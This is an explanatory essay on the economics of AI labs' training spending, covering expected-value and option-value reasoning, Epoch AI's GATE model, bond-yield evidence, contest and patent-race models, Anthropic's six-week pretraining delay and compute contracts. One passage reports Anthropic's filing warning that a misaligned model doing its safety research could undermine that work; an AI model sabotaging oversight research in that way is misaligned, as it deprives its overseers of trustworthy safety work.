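The expected-value rule also treats a 1% chance of $10 trillion as equal to a certain $100 billion. A fund with hundreds of investments can reasonably use this rule, but a lab that loses its bet may go bankrupt. Rivals' spending affects the decision too, because it changes how much a lab's own spending improves its chances of success.

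### The option to continue

A lab can train one model, look at the results and then decide whether to pay for the next, so each run gives it information as well as a product.

Suppose a large training programme would cost $100 billion and has a 5% chance of returning $1 trillion. Its expected return is only $50 billion, so the lab shouldn't commit to it now. But a smaller run, which loses $5 billion, would reveal whether the programme will work. If q is the chance that it works, R its return, K its cost and L the loss on the smaller run:

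**value of running the test = q × (R − K) − L**

The test is worth 5% of $900 billion, minus $5 billion, or $40 billion.

Real results are less clear. Suppose the smaller run gives a promising result 90% of the time if the programme would work and 20% of the time if it wouldn't. The lab would see a promising result 23.5% of the time. Averaged over all outcomes, continuing only in those cases would cost $23.5 billion and return $45 billion, so the test would still be worth $16.5 billion after subtracting the $5 billion cost of the smaller run. If the two percentages were 60% and 40%, continuing after a promising result would cost an average of $41 billion and return $30 billion. The lab should stop whatever the result, so the $5 billion spent on the smaller run would be wasted.

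A training run that loses money has option value only if its result could change the lab's next decision and the lab is free to stop. Long compute contracts make stopping harder. The lab also gains less from doing the run itself if it can wait and learn from a rival. For example, DeepSeek roughly matched OpenAI's o1 reasoning model about four months after OpenAI had shown that the approach worked.

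### GATE

The most detailed economic model of this bet is Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), short for Growth and AI Transition Endogenous. It has three linked parts:

- **Compute:** spending on chips, data centres and research increases "effective compute", which is computing power adjusted for better algorithms.
- **Automation:** more effective compute lets AI do a larger share of work tasks and supplies more "digital workers" to do them.
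- **Production:** digital workers, people and capital together produce the world's output, and part of that output pays for more AI.

In the model, a single planner decides how much the world consumes and invests each year to maximize lifetime wellbeing. With the default settings, the planner invests $25 trillion in AI in 2025, or 24% of world output. The four largest cloud companies planned to spend nearly $400 billion on all their capital projects that year, about a sixtieth as much. Potlogea and Ho take the gap as some evidence that the world is investing too little in AI, rather than too much, as it would in a bubble.

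The planner spends so much so early because every year of delay in automating work costs trillions of dollars. This result depends on the strong assumptions that AI can do any task with enough compute and, by default, that the planner knows how much compute that takes. Another assumption is that AI can replace people in physical jobs without robots, which Epoch AI says leads to unrealistic predictions such as the huge initial investment.

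The planner also acts for the whole world, so it counts all the benefits. This amounts to assuming a 100% share of the value and certain success in the expected-value rule. A lab that expects to keep a tenth of the value, and might fail, has much less reason to spend, so GATE's results can't show that OpenAI or Anthropic should spend more.

Potlogea and Ho tested some of this. They first assumed that developers fail to capture much of the benefit of their research, and initial investment barely changed. But this adjustment covers only research, so it doesn't show what happens when the companies that buy the chips keep little of the value. They then added a 50% chance that AI can never automate more than 30% of tasks. With both changes, initial investment fell from 24% to about 15% of world output, still far above actual spending.

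In this version, the planner considers several possible relationships between compute and automation. They look identical at first, but some level off before AI can do everything. As models grow, the planner rules out the relationships that don't fit the results and changes its spending. *GATE* (2025) explains that uncertainty can delay investment, partly because the planner dislikes risk. Uncertainty makes a huge early commitment less attractive, but it also makes a cheap test more valuable, which is why the $5 billion test in the earlier example was worth running.

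GATE's growth forecasts are also extreme. Under the model's default settings, world output grows 23% in 2027, which astonished the hosts of *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, a podcast episode about the model. Potlogea and Ho themselves call that figure "extremely unlikely". The model omits rivalry between labs and shortages of training data, but it also omits AI's effect on research in other fields, which would raise growth. Epoch AI recommends using it to understand how investment, automation and growth affect one another, not to make precise predictions.

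A newer model by Wachter and Wachter (2026) combines large US technology firms' actual AI investment with industry forecasts to infer how much growth investors expect, as Andrews and Farboodi (2026) explain in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* The inferred growth is high but very uncertain. Actual spending may therefore be lower than GATE's assumptions would justify but higher than ordinary growth would.

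### What Anthropic tells investors

Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as a plan to "close the loop" by building AI that improves AI. He writes that the company expects to lose to its rivals if the plan fails. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase, and that its engineers shipped about eight times as much code per quarter as before 2025. Research hasn't necessarily sped up by as much as code output.

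If AI speeds up research, each dollar of training could raise a lab's chance of success more, or bring the prize closer. In the earlier example, moving the start of automation from ten years away to five raised the justified spending by 61%. But if every lab's research speeds up equally, the prize arrives sooner but no lab becomes more likely to win it.

The prospectus also describes how this plan could fail. It warns that Anthropic's models "increasingly perform our research, including our safety research", and that a misaligned model could undermine that work, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. Amodei puts the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25%. A 25% chance of extinction cuts a shareholder's expected payoff by about a quarter, but the expected-value rule leaves out the harm to everyone else.

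Anthropic isn't legally required to maximize profit either. As a public benefit corporation, it must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of other people it affects and its stated public purpose, according to its filing. It could give up some of the captured value for safety, or decline to train a model that would pass the expected-value test. In June it called for an industry-wide pause in AI development while preparing to sell shares.

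### Who would capture the gains

Suppose AI can do a $50,000-a-year job for $5,000 in running costs. A lab with no rivals could charge an employer almost $50,000. If several labs offer equally good models, competition might push the price down to $6,500. The employer would then save $43,500, and the lab it hires would earn $1,500 after running costs, or 3% of the wage. Employers that compete with each other might pass most of their savings on to their customers.

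Some evidence supports this objection. After DeepSeek released R1, shares of AI suppliers fell and shares of companies likely to use AI rose. According to Axios, AI is unlikely to be a winner-take-all market.

However, Sevilla and colleagues point out that industries with only a few companies often have high profits. Customers might also find it harder to leave a model that keeps learning from their work. Even a small share of the returns could be enough to justify the investment. If a lab would keep 1% of a $100 trillion prize, raising its chance of success by one percentage point still justifies spending $10 billion, twice the R&D cost that Sevilla and colleagues assigned to GPT-5.

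Axios expects most large investors to own a piece of all the big AI companies. Such investors care less about which lab wins than about how much of the gains from AI the labs keep in total. If competition passes those gains to users, owning every lab doesn't help, but owning shares in the companies that use AI might.

Governments could also take some of the profit. Nolan lists possible nationalization among the political risks in Anthropic's filing, along with the company's dispute with the Pentagon. Potlogea and Ho suggest that investors may expect regulation or punitive taxes, which would help explain why actual spending is so far below GATE's. If a lab faced a 30% chance of seizure without compensation and otherwise a 50% tax, its owners would keep 35% of the expected profit, or $35 billion of the $100 billion in the example. But a government might compensate the owners, or keep taxes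 low to attract AI companies.

### What money would be worth

Economists usually assume that an extra dollar matters less to someone who is already rich. A common formula is:

**value of a future dollar relative to one today = (future consumption ÷ present consumption)^−γ**

Andrews and Farboodi use a γ of 2 in one of their calculations. At that value, if AI made investors three times as rich as they would otherwise have been, each dollar would be worth a ninth as much to them. The $10 trillion prize would count as $1.1 trillion, and the justified spending would fall from $100 billion to $11 billion. If the economy became so rich that people could have anything they wanted, extra money would be worth nothing to them.

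But AI may not make everyone rich. Workers who fear losing their jobs might buy AI shares as insurance, because the shares would pay off when their wages fell. Andrews and Farboodi cite Chen (2026), who gives hedging as one reason AI progress might raise share prices.

Money could also matter more in such a future. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) presents a model in which each household's share of AI labour depends on its wealth when transformative AI arrives. In the model, households therefore compete to be wealthy by then, and one-year interest rates rise to 10–16% beforehand. On that view, a very productive future makes an early stake in AI more valuable.

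### What interest rates suggest

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that interest rates can reveal whether investors expect transformative AI. People who expect to be much richer have less reason to save, and so do people who expect to be dead. Lenders must then offer a higher real interest rate, meaning the rate after inflation. Leaving out uncertainty, which encourages saving:

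**real interest rate ≈ impatience + γ × expected growth + annual chance of extinction**

If γ is 2, expecting growth to be 5 percentage points faster raises the real interest rate by 10 points. In an earlier post, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish noted that 30- to 50-year real rates were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was probably decades away or markets were badly underestimating it.

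Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth can bring entirely new goods as well as more of the old ones. Someone who expected an expensive life-extending treatment in 2040 might save more today, which would hold interest rates down.

Low rates are also weak evidence against a small chance of transformative AI. If investors see a 5% chance that money becomes worthless within 30 years, and nothing else changes, a 30-year bond loses 5% of its value. Its yield, the annual return to a buyer who holds it to the end, rises by only 0.17 percentage points. A 50% chance would raise the yield by about 2.3 points. Low long-term rates therefore suggest that most investors aren't confident such a future is coming, but in the example, one percentage point of probability was enough to justify spending $100 billion.

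Andrews and Farboodi studied changes in US government bond yields around 30 model releases by Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI between November 2022 and December 2025. On average, long-term yields fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points for some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks. Yields fell mainly around releases after which forecasters on the website Metaculus expected general AI sooner. No small group of releases accounted for the pattern, and it remained when they controlled for other economic news, though not every result stayed statistically significant.

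This is the opposite of what Chow and colleagues' argument predicts if good AI news raises expected growth. In a simple version of their model, Andrews and Farboodi find that the average release lowered expected annual growth by 0.049 percentage points, or the annual chance of an extreme outcome, such as extinction or unlimited abundance, by 0.098 points. It would be odd if faster AI progress made investors more pessimistic about growth, so economists have proposed other explanations:

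- Maresca (2026) suggests that AI moves wealth to people who own risky assets, leaving the households that set bond prices expecting to consume less.
- Caballero (2026) suggests that the gains go to wealthy people who save a lot, which raises demand for safe bonds.
- Kung and colleagues (2026) suggest that AI improves the government's finances and makes its debt safer. Howard Kung and James Paron also discuss the puzzle in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*.

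In Caballero's explanation, the owners of capital keep much of the gain, which gives a lab's backers more reason to bet on training. In Kung's, some of the gain goes to the government, and if the government collects its share by taxing AI companies, their shareholders keep less.

*Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) found that bond yields rose by about 0.1 percentage points around the typical release of an open-weight model. The cumulative effect of open and closed releases together was hard to distinguish from zero. Investors may expect closed models to enrich a few owners and open ones to spread the gains more widely, which would fit Caballero's explanation. If so, bond yields depend partly on who investors expect to capture the gains from AI, and a lab's share of those gains could shrink even as transformative AI becomes more likely.

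## How competition for a single prize raises spending

A lab's share of the gains from AI depends partly on how much its rivals spend. Economists call this a contest, in which firms spend money they can't get back, competing for a prize that only one or a few of them receive. A lab that spends more raises its own chances and lowers its rivals', which gives them a reason to spend more too. Together, the labs can therefore spend far more than a single company that owned them all would.

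### The Tullock contest

In the simplest contest, named after the economist Gordon Tullock, a firm's chance of winning equals its share of total spending. If the prize is worth V, the firm spends x and all firms together spend X, its expected profit is:

**V × x ÷ X − x**

The firm should keep spending until one more dollar adds exactly a dollar to its expected winnings. With rivals' spending held fixed, that happens when V × (X − x) ÷ X² = 1. If n identical firms all follow this rule, X is n times x, and each firm spends:

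**x = V × (n − 1) ÷ n²**

Four labs competing for a $1 trillion prize would spend $187.5 billion each, or $750 billion in all, which is 75% of the prize. Economists call this share rent dissipation. Each lab would have an expected profit of $62.5 billion, but three of the four would lose everything they spent.

As the number of labs grows, each lab spends less but total spending rises. Two labs would spend $250 billion each, or $500 billion in total, while ten would spend $90 billion each, or $900 billion in total.

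The formula can also be used to estimate how large a prize would justify a given amount of spending. If OpenAI spends about half of its $50 billion compute budget for 2026 on R&D, the same share as in 2025, that spending will come to about $25 billion, or $125 billion over five years at the same rate. In a four-firm contest, $125 billion is the right amount for a firm to spend if the prize is worth about $670 billion, which is less than half of what Anthropic was worth at its IPO. Spending on this scale could therefore make sense even to a lab that doesn't expect transformative AI.

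Spending may affect the chance of winning more or less than Tullock's rule assumes. A common extension raises each firm's spending to a power R before calculating the shares, which multiplies equilibrium spending by R. If R is 0.5, luck matters more and each of the four labs spends about $94 billion. If R is 4/3, their combined spending equals the whole $1 trillion prize.

### The all-pay auction

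In an all-pay auction, the highest spender wins for certain and the losers still pay. Suppose two labs compete for $1 trillion. If one lab knew the other would spend $400 billion, it would spend slightly more and win. The other lab would then want to spend more, or spend nothing. No fixed pair of amounts is stable, so each lab has to make its spending unpredictable.

In equilibrium, each lab picks an amount at random between zero and $1 trillion, with every amount equally likely. A lab that spends $300 billion wins 30% of the time, so its expected winnings are also $300 billion. The same holds for any other amount in that range, so neither lab can do better by changing its strategy. On average, each lab spends $500 billion and the two together spend $1 trillion, the full value of the prize, though half the time their combined spending is higher than that.

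Labs spend much less when the contest is uneven. If the prize is worth $1 trillion to one lab and $500 billion to the other, the weaker lab stays out half the time, and the stronger one never needs to spend more than $500 billion. Together they spend $375 billion on average, compared with $1 trillion when the prize is worth $1 trillion to both.

Competition in AI is probably closer to a Tullock contest with a lot of luck, because very large training runs can disappoint, as those for GPT-4.5 and Behemoth did.

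### Patent races

Labs also compete to finish first. The best-known models of such races come from patent research around 1980. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, note that in the early models the speed of research depends on a single investment choice. The models differ in when firms pay.

In Loury's model (1979), a firm pays x once, at the start. This gives it a chance h(x) per unit of time of succeeding, while its rivals have a combined chance a. The probability that nobody has succeeded by time t is e^(−(h + a)t). With a discount rate of r, the firm's expected profit is:

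**V × h(x) ÷ (r + h(x) + a) − x**

When another rival enters, a rises, so the same investment is less likely to win but costs just as much. Each firm therefore spends less, but total spending rises and someone succeeds sooner.

In Lee and Wilde's model (1980), a firm pays x per unit of time until somebody wins:

**(V × h(x) − x) ÷ (r + h(x) + a)**

In this model, more rivals make each firm spend faster. A firm that succeeds gains V but gives up its place in the race, which was worth W because the firm might have won later. The firm increases its spending until h′(x) × (V − W) = 1, where h′(x) is the extra chance of success from one more dollar. More rivals reduce W, because a firm that waits is more likely to lose, so succeeding now becomes more attractive. Rivals also shorten the race, so each firm pays for fewer years.

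The table compares the two models for a $1 trillion prize and a 10% discount rate. A firm that spends x billion dollars has a √x percent chance of success per year, so spending $100 billion gives it a 10% chance per year.

| Number of firms | Each firm's spending if it pays once | Each firm's yearly spending if it pays until someone wins | Average length of the race with yearly payments |
|---|---|---|---|
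| 1 | $125 billion | $17.2 billion | 24 years |
| 2 | $112 billion | $18.9 billion | 11.5 years |
| 4 | $78 billion | $20.8 billion | 5.5 years |

Both models partly describe AI labs. Labs can cut hiring or short-term chip rental if a rival pulls ahead, but they can't easily cancel multi-year compute contracts. The more a lab commits in advance, the closer it is to Loury's case, in which an extra rival makes it spend less.

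### Leaders and challengers

Gilbert and Newbery argued in 1982 that a leader often has more to lose than a challenger has to gain. Suppose a leader earns $100 billion a year with no close rival. If a challenger develops an equally good product, competition lowers prices and each company earns $35 billion a year. The leader would pay up to $65 billion a year to prevent this, while the challenger would pay only up to $35 billion a year to achieve it. The leader would outbid the challenger whenever two competing firms earn less in total than one firm would alone.

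Reinganum showed in 1983 that the result can reverse when nobody knows who will succeed or when. A leader earns money from the product that the innovation will replace, so finishing sooner ends that income sooner. Suppose one firm in the two-firm race with yearly payments earns $20 billion a year from a product that the innovation will make worthless. It would spend $14.4 billion a year on research, and its challenger would spend $18.7 billion.

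Which argument fits a lab depends on how completely a new model replaces the old one. New Claude models take many of their customers from older Claude models, as in Reinganum's case. But a modest improvement that leaves the leader's other products valuable is closer to Gilbert and Newbery's.

In the 1980s, Harris and Vickers studied races with several stages. A firm that falls far enough behind may give up, because the leader can respond to anything it does and still finish first. The leader can then slow down, so spending is highest when the firms are level.

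xAI, whose parent rents data centres to Anthropic, looks like a laggard that has partly withdrawn. Meta used its advertising profits to keep competing after its setback with Behemoth, whereas firms in these economic models decide whether to continue based only on their chances of winning the prize.

### Models of the AI race

In *Concentrating Intelligence*, Korinek and Vipra (2024) examine whether the AI market could tip, meaning that one company's advantage grows until rivals can't catch up. They argue that economies of scale in computing, data and skilled staff push the market towards a few firms. Writing for INET, an economics research institute, Korinek urged policymakers to act quickly to prevent a winner-take-all outcome. However, Korinek and Vipra's paper also contains evidence of strong competition, according to a summary titled *Korinek & Vipra — Concentrating Intelligence*. Labs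 were cutting prices almost as if their products were identical, and one entrant reached the top group within 17 months.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much a contest could speed up research. In its model, labs race to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab decides what share of its compute to devote to making its models more capable. Finishing earlier improves a lab's odds of winning a commercial prize, and a one-year head start multiplies its odds against a rival by 2.5. Faster research also raises the chance of a catastrophe that would leave every lab with nothing.

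| Gan's scenario | Compute spent on capability research | Time to finish |
|---|---|---|
| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 months |
| Two labs racing | 11% | 28 months |
| Four labs racing | 95%, the maximum allowed | 15 months |
| Three labs, head starts half as valuable | 8% | 29 months |
| Three labs, head starts worth nothing | 0.33% | 55 months |
| One rule for all labs, chosen for their joint profit | 0.06% | 69 months |

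A lab in the race takes the prize from other labs and exposes them to the danger its research creates. It ignores both harms, which a common rule would take into account. The two harms reinforce each other, because a lab that counts only a third of the danger gives more weight to everything it gains from speed.

The 50% figure is an assumption, because Gan chose the value of a head start so that three labs would spend half their compute on research. The model therefore can't show that real labs race this hard. The other rows show that halving the value of a head start cuts research from 50% of compute to 8%. The model also leaves out revenue from sales during the race, so its labs have no commercial reason to keep chips for customers.

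In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms earn profits continuously as they compete, and each earns more when its own technology improves and less when its rival's does. Advancing the frontier risks a disaster that ends both firms' profits. When the risk is low compared with the extra profit, a firm keeps advancing whatever its rival does. When the risk is high, each firm would rather stop, but only if the other stops too.

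If both firms can see immediately when the other stops, they eventually stop, though no earlier than a monopolist would. If they find out slowly, both may race until a disaster occurs, because neither can count on the other to stop too. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) adds a delay between when a lab develops a capability and when it releases it, which makes a rival's progress harder to see.

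### How well AI fits these models

The argument that there is a single large prize depends mostly on what might happen later. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI progress has been much faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI increasingly helps to build the next generation. If the lab with the best model can use it to do research faster than anyone else, a lead of a few months could become permanent.

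So far, leads have tended to shrink. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) tracked every model version sold on OpenRouter from February 2024 to October 2026. A typical frontier version lost half its share of revenue within 12 weeks of its launch period and 96% within a year. Newer models from rival developers took about four fifths of the lost share, and price cuts explained almost none of the loss.

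A developer's overall position lasts longer than any one version. After a release put a developer ahead, its lead in ability shrank by roughly 40% to 50% over a year, but the revenue it had gained did not measurably decline. Revenue is also concentrated, with the ten best-selling versions earning 88% of customer spending in a typical week. Large corporate customers, which OpenRouter mostly lacks, probably change models more slowly.

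There may also be several prizes. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (2026) models developers that divide their investment among capabilities such as mathematics, coding and science. It also finds that use has become more spread out across developers. OpenAI and Anthropic both earn tens of billions of dollars a year, which wouldn't happen if one winner took everything. *Power Couple?* (2026) finds that a market too small to support competition may end up with one developer, but AI in 2026 is not such a market.

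Sharing the market doesn't necessarily reduce spending, though. Suppose each lab receives a share of the $1 trillion equal to its share of total spending, instead of a chance of winning all of it. The expected profit is exactly the same, so the labs still spend $750 billion, with less risk. Spending falls only if part of the prize goes to each lab however much it spends. If the labs divide a fraction s equally and compete for the rest:

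**x = (1 − s) × V × (n − 1) ÷ n²**

Leaks reduce spending too. Suppose each dollar of a lab's research does its rivals as much good as k dollars of their own, because they copy its methods or train on its models' answers. Equilibrium spending is then:

**x = V × (n − 1) ÷ n² × (1 − k) ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × k)**

If k is 1, research gives no lab an advantage, so nobody spends anything to get ahead. Similarly, Gan finds that if every lab publishes its discoveries immediately, the labs slow to the pace that a common rule would set. Real labs keep much of their research private, and copying takes months, so there is still some reward for being first.

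A lab spends more on training if it can sell models during the race. If each dollar of training brings in m dollars of gross profit before the race ends, the net cost of that dollar is 1 − m dollars, and the lab spends 1/(1 − m) times as much as it would without those sales. GPT-5 and the models sold alongside it brought in about 40 cents per dollar before OpenAI replaced GPT-5.

| Four labs, $1 trillion prize | Spending per lab | Total spending | Total after gross profit |
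|---|---|---|---|
| Basic contest | $187.5 billion | $750 billion | $750 billion |
| Labs divide 60% of the prize equally | $75 billion | $300 billion | $300 billion |
| Rivals get a quarter of the benefit of each dollar | $80 billion | $321 billion | $321 billion |
| Each dollar brings back 40 cents | $312.5 billion | $1,250 billion | $750 billion |
| All three changes | $54 billion | $214 billion | $129 billion |

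In the fourth row, the labs together spend more than the whole prize, yet each still expects to make money. Total spending above the value of winning therefore doesn't prove that anyone made a mistake. The amount investors have to provide, shown in the last column, is the better figure to compare with the value of winning.

Frequent changes of leader need not change total spending. If the four labs compete for ten successive prizes of $100 billion, each spends $18.75 billion per round, and their combined spending over the ten rounds is still $750 billion. But a lab that loses one round can win the next, so it has less reason to drop out than in Harris and Vickers's races. In June 2026, Axios put Anthropic ahead but said its lead might not last.

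Even if labs spend too much from their owners' point of view, society may benefit. In a pure Tullock contest, spending only decides who wins, but AI research also improves the product for users. Zhang and colleagues estimate that when a developer improves its model, the profit it takes from rivals is about three quarters of the extra benefit that customers get without paying for it. By that measure, labs invest too little for society as a whole, because customers gain more than rivals lose. The estimate holds rivals' strategies fixed, though a simple game in which developers choose when to release models gives the same answer. The estimate also leaves out the risk of catastrophe, which is the main reason labs in Gan's model would do better to slow down.

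### Anthropic's six-week delay

Anthropic tested part of this theory in late 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) announced that the company had delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said it wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, and that no incident had prompted the decision. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees from advancing its models to projects such as alignment.

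Amodei called six weeks very substantial in a race where leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Based on Gan's figures, a lab three months ahead of two equal rivals has roughly a 38.5% chance of winning the prize. If it loses six weeks of that lead, its chance falls to about 36%, which costs it $24 billion in expected winnings if the prize is $1 trillion. If it regains five of those weeks before the finish, the cost is about $4 billion.

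In Gan's model, only the gap between labs matters, so a delay does not hurt a lab if its rivals lose the same amount of time. OpenAI had already paused its model training after a security breach that summer, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) thought safety problems had slowed OpenAI by about six weeks that autumn. Another wondered whether Anthropic had finished pre-training one set of models and would have spent the time on post-training anyway. If so, the pause set Anthropic back very little.

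The models' predictions differ on how rivals would respond if the leader slowed down alone. In the four-firm Tullock contest, if one lab publicly cut its spending by $10 billion, each of the others would add about $2 billion, replacing 60% of the cut. In Gan's baseline, rivals don't respond to a small slowdown and slow only part of the way in response to a large one. In both models, one lab's restraint achieves much less than a rule that binds all of them.

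Anthropic's stated policy before the delay was close to that conclusion. Mowshowitz read its October prospectus as saying that the company would admit outside evaluators on its own but would slow down only as part of an industry-wide effort. Amodei had made the same distinction in September. The November delay therefore went somewhat further than the prospectus suggested, though six weeks is much less than the year or two that Amodei thought could greatly reduce the risks.

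Some doubt that Anthropic wants to slow down at all. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic was winning the race when it called for restraint. An industry-wide limit could help a leader stay ahead, so Anthropic's support for one is weak evidence that it would give up profit for safety. A delay that rivals don't match is stronger evidence, if Anthropic really loses part of its lead. Amodei says the company has often given up revenue or much of its lead for its mission, but he also accepts that being ahead speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that Anthropic's racing leads others to race.

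If the labs are in a prisoner's dilemma, as Axios put it in a headline, each does better by racing whatever the others do, so Anthropic's example won't change their behaviour. If Fudenberg and Koh's high-risk case applies, rivals might follow a lab that visibly stopped. In January 2026 Amodei and Google DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, both said they would favour a pause if every competitor joined, which fits the high-risk case better. But a temporary delay can't show which case applies, because rivals know it will end.

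Outside evaluators could make a longer slowdown easier to verify. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions. Fudenberg and Koh find that when firms only moderately trust each other, better monitoring can backfire at first. If a lab can quickly confirm that its rival has stopped, it has a reason to wait for the rival to stop first. Monitoring has to become even faster before both labs are willing to stop immediately.

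## Contracting for compute before revenue is known

A lab has to order most of its compute one to two years before it can use it, because suppliers need that long to build or reserve a data centre. Revenue forecasts that far ahead can be several times too high or too low. A lab with $10 billion of annualized revenue would have $160 billion two years later if revenue grew fourfold a year, and $1 trillion if it grew tenfold. Anthropic's revenue has grown at close to each of these rates at different times since 2024.

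### Amodei's bankruptcy example

Amodei described the danger of ordering compute based on expected revenue to Patel in February 2026. Anthropic had started the year with about $10 billion of annualized revenue, after growing tenfold a year. At that pace, revenue would reach $100 billion within a year and $1 trillion by late 2027. Anthropic could order $1 trillion of compute a year starting then, for a total of $5 trillion over five years. But if revenue came to only $800 billion, he said, "there's no hedge on earth" that could save the company from bankruptcy.

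In that case the lab would be $200 billion a year short before paying any staff. If revenue grew fivefold a year instead of tenfold, it would reach $250 billion, and the shortfall would be $750 billion.

The example is extreme because the lab commits all of its forecast revenue to compute. A lab that commits 58 cents per forecast dollar, which is what Anthropic spent in the third quarter of 2026, can still pay for its compute if revenue is 42% below the forecast. Amodei made the same point when he called margins the buffer between buying too much and buying too little.

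Patel asked why Anthropic held back on buying compute if Amodei expected AI as capable as a "country of geniuses" within a year or two. Amodei answered that he was confident about the technology but not about how soon trillions in revenue would follow, which could take one year, two, or conceivably five. Patel replied that a lab gains from buying $1 trillion of compute if its competitor does. Amodei agreed there was some gain but thought the risk of bankruptcy mattered more.

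Anthropic bought too little compute for 2026. Demand for its coding and office agents surprised the company, according to The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months*. Its third-quarter sales came to $68 billion annualized, which is more than it would have reached by the end of the year if sales had grown fivefold. Renting short-term compute to catch up cost perhaps $1 billion or $2 billion extra that quarter, and Anthropic may also have lost some customers because of the shortage. These costs are small compared with a gap of $200 billion a year.

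### OpenAI's larger plans

Amodei complained that some unnamed rivals were "YOLOing" and had "not written down the spreadsheet". He competes with them, so his view of their planning isn't neutral. But OpenAI has clearly been more willing to plan on fast growth. In February 2026 it told investors that it would spend about $600 billion on compute by 2030. By July it had raised the projection to $750 billion to give its models an edge, according to *OpenAI compute spending to reportedly rise from US$600B to US$750B* (Hess, 2026).

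A company presentation from the same month gives an even higher figure of $856 billion for 2026 to 2030, as Stan (2026) reports in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*. That figure covers "compute and infrastructure", which may be a broader category. The presentation also forecasts that revenue will rise from about $36 billion in 2026 to $350 billion in 2030. If revenue grows by the same percentage each year, it will total about $760 billion over the five years, less than the planned spending on compute and infrastructure alone.

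OpenAI expects to use up $278 billion of cash over the period, and its partners will finance much of the construction. If revenue reached only $175 billion in 2030, OpenAI would take in about $300 billion less over the five years, and its cash needs would roughly double unless it cut costs.

OpenAI may still be short of compute. An unnamed source told *The New York Times* in September that the company felt it had far too little, according to 鲍 and 张's Chinese news report *报道：OpenAI预计2030年算力支出7500亿美元*. But a shortage in 2026 doesn't show how much compute OpenAI will need in 2030.

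### The newsvendor rule

Economists call this kind of decision the newsvendor problem, after a newspaper seller who must stock copies before knowing how many people will want one. Let u be the profit a lab loses for each unit of compute it is short, and o the loss on each unit it buys and can't use. If F is the probability that demand turns out to be below the amount the lab has bought, one more unit earns u with probability 1 − F and loses o with probability F. The lab should keep buying until the two balance, which happens when:

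**F = u ÷ (u + o)**

In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic earned $2.08 of revenue per dollar of compute. If the next dollar of compute earned the same, u would be $1.08. If unused compute is worth nothing, o is $1 and F is 52%. The lab should then buy enough compute to meet demand at the 52nd percentile of its forecast, close to its middle estimate.

The table applies the rule to a hypothetical lab whose middle forecast is that it can use $100 billion of compute. The lab thinks there is about a two-thirds chance that the true figure will be between $50 billion and $200 billion.

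| Assumption | u | o | Percentile | Compute to buy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unused compute is worthless | $1.08 | $1.00 | 52nd | $103 billion |
| Resale recovers half the cost | $1.08 | $0.50 | 68th | $139 billion |
| The lab can cancel a year's capacity after 90 days | $1.08 | $0.25 | 81st | $185 billion |
| Overbuying threatens the firm | $1.08 | $3.00 | 26th | $65 billion |
| Short-term compute is available at a 50% premium | $0.50 | $1.00 | 33rd | $74 billion |
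| The next dollar of compute earns $1.25 | $0.25 | $1.00 | 20th | $56 billion |

The last row matters because $2.08 is an average over all of Anthropic's compute, including what it used for research, rather than the return on the next unit. Anthropic's revenue rose by about $3 for each extra dollar of compute between the first and second quarters, which would put the right purchase at the 67th percentile, but by only $1.25 between the second and third, which would put it at the 20th. Neither figure isolates the return on extra compute, because prices and the amount of research also changed.

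Resale is also least reliable when a lab needs it most. SpaceX could rent xAI's data centres to Anthropic because Anthropic was short of compute. If demand fell at every lab at once, all of them would be trying to sell compute, and o would be close to $1 again.

Amodei has said that Anthropic plans around a low-growth scenario near the 10th percentile, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). If he meant that Anthropic buys only enough compute for that scenario, the newsvendor rule would imply that it treats each unused dollar of compute as a loss of nearly $10. He more likely meant that the company should survive if growth is that low. In the table's example, demand at the 10th percentile is $41 billion of compute, which would bring in about $86 billion at $2.08 of revenue per dollar of compute. The lab could therefore pay for up to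 $86 billion of compute, before other costs, and more if it had savings.

### Take-or-pay contracts

Under a take-or-pay contract, the buyer must pay for the capacity it reserved even if it doesn't use it. Anthropic has three large take-or-pay contracts with cloud companies (Sean, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*).

| Supplier | Minimum spending | Period | Average per year |
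|---|---|---|---|
| Google | $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | $16.5 billion |
| Amazon | $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | $11.0 billion |
| Microsoft | $44.9 billion | November 2026 to June 2033 | $6.7 billion |

If Anthropic bought only $100 billion of compute from Google by July 2033, it would still have to pay the other $21.3 billion. Anthropic can leave any of the three contracts if the supplier commits a serious breach and doesn't fix it. It can also cancel blocks of capacity that Microsoft fails to deliver.

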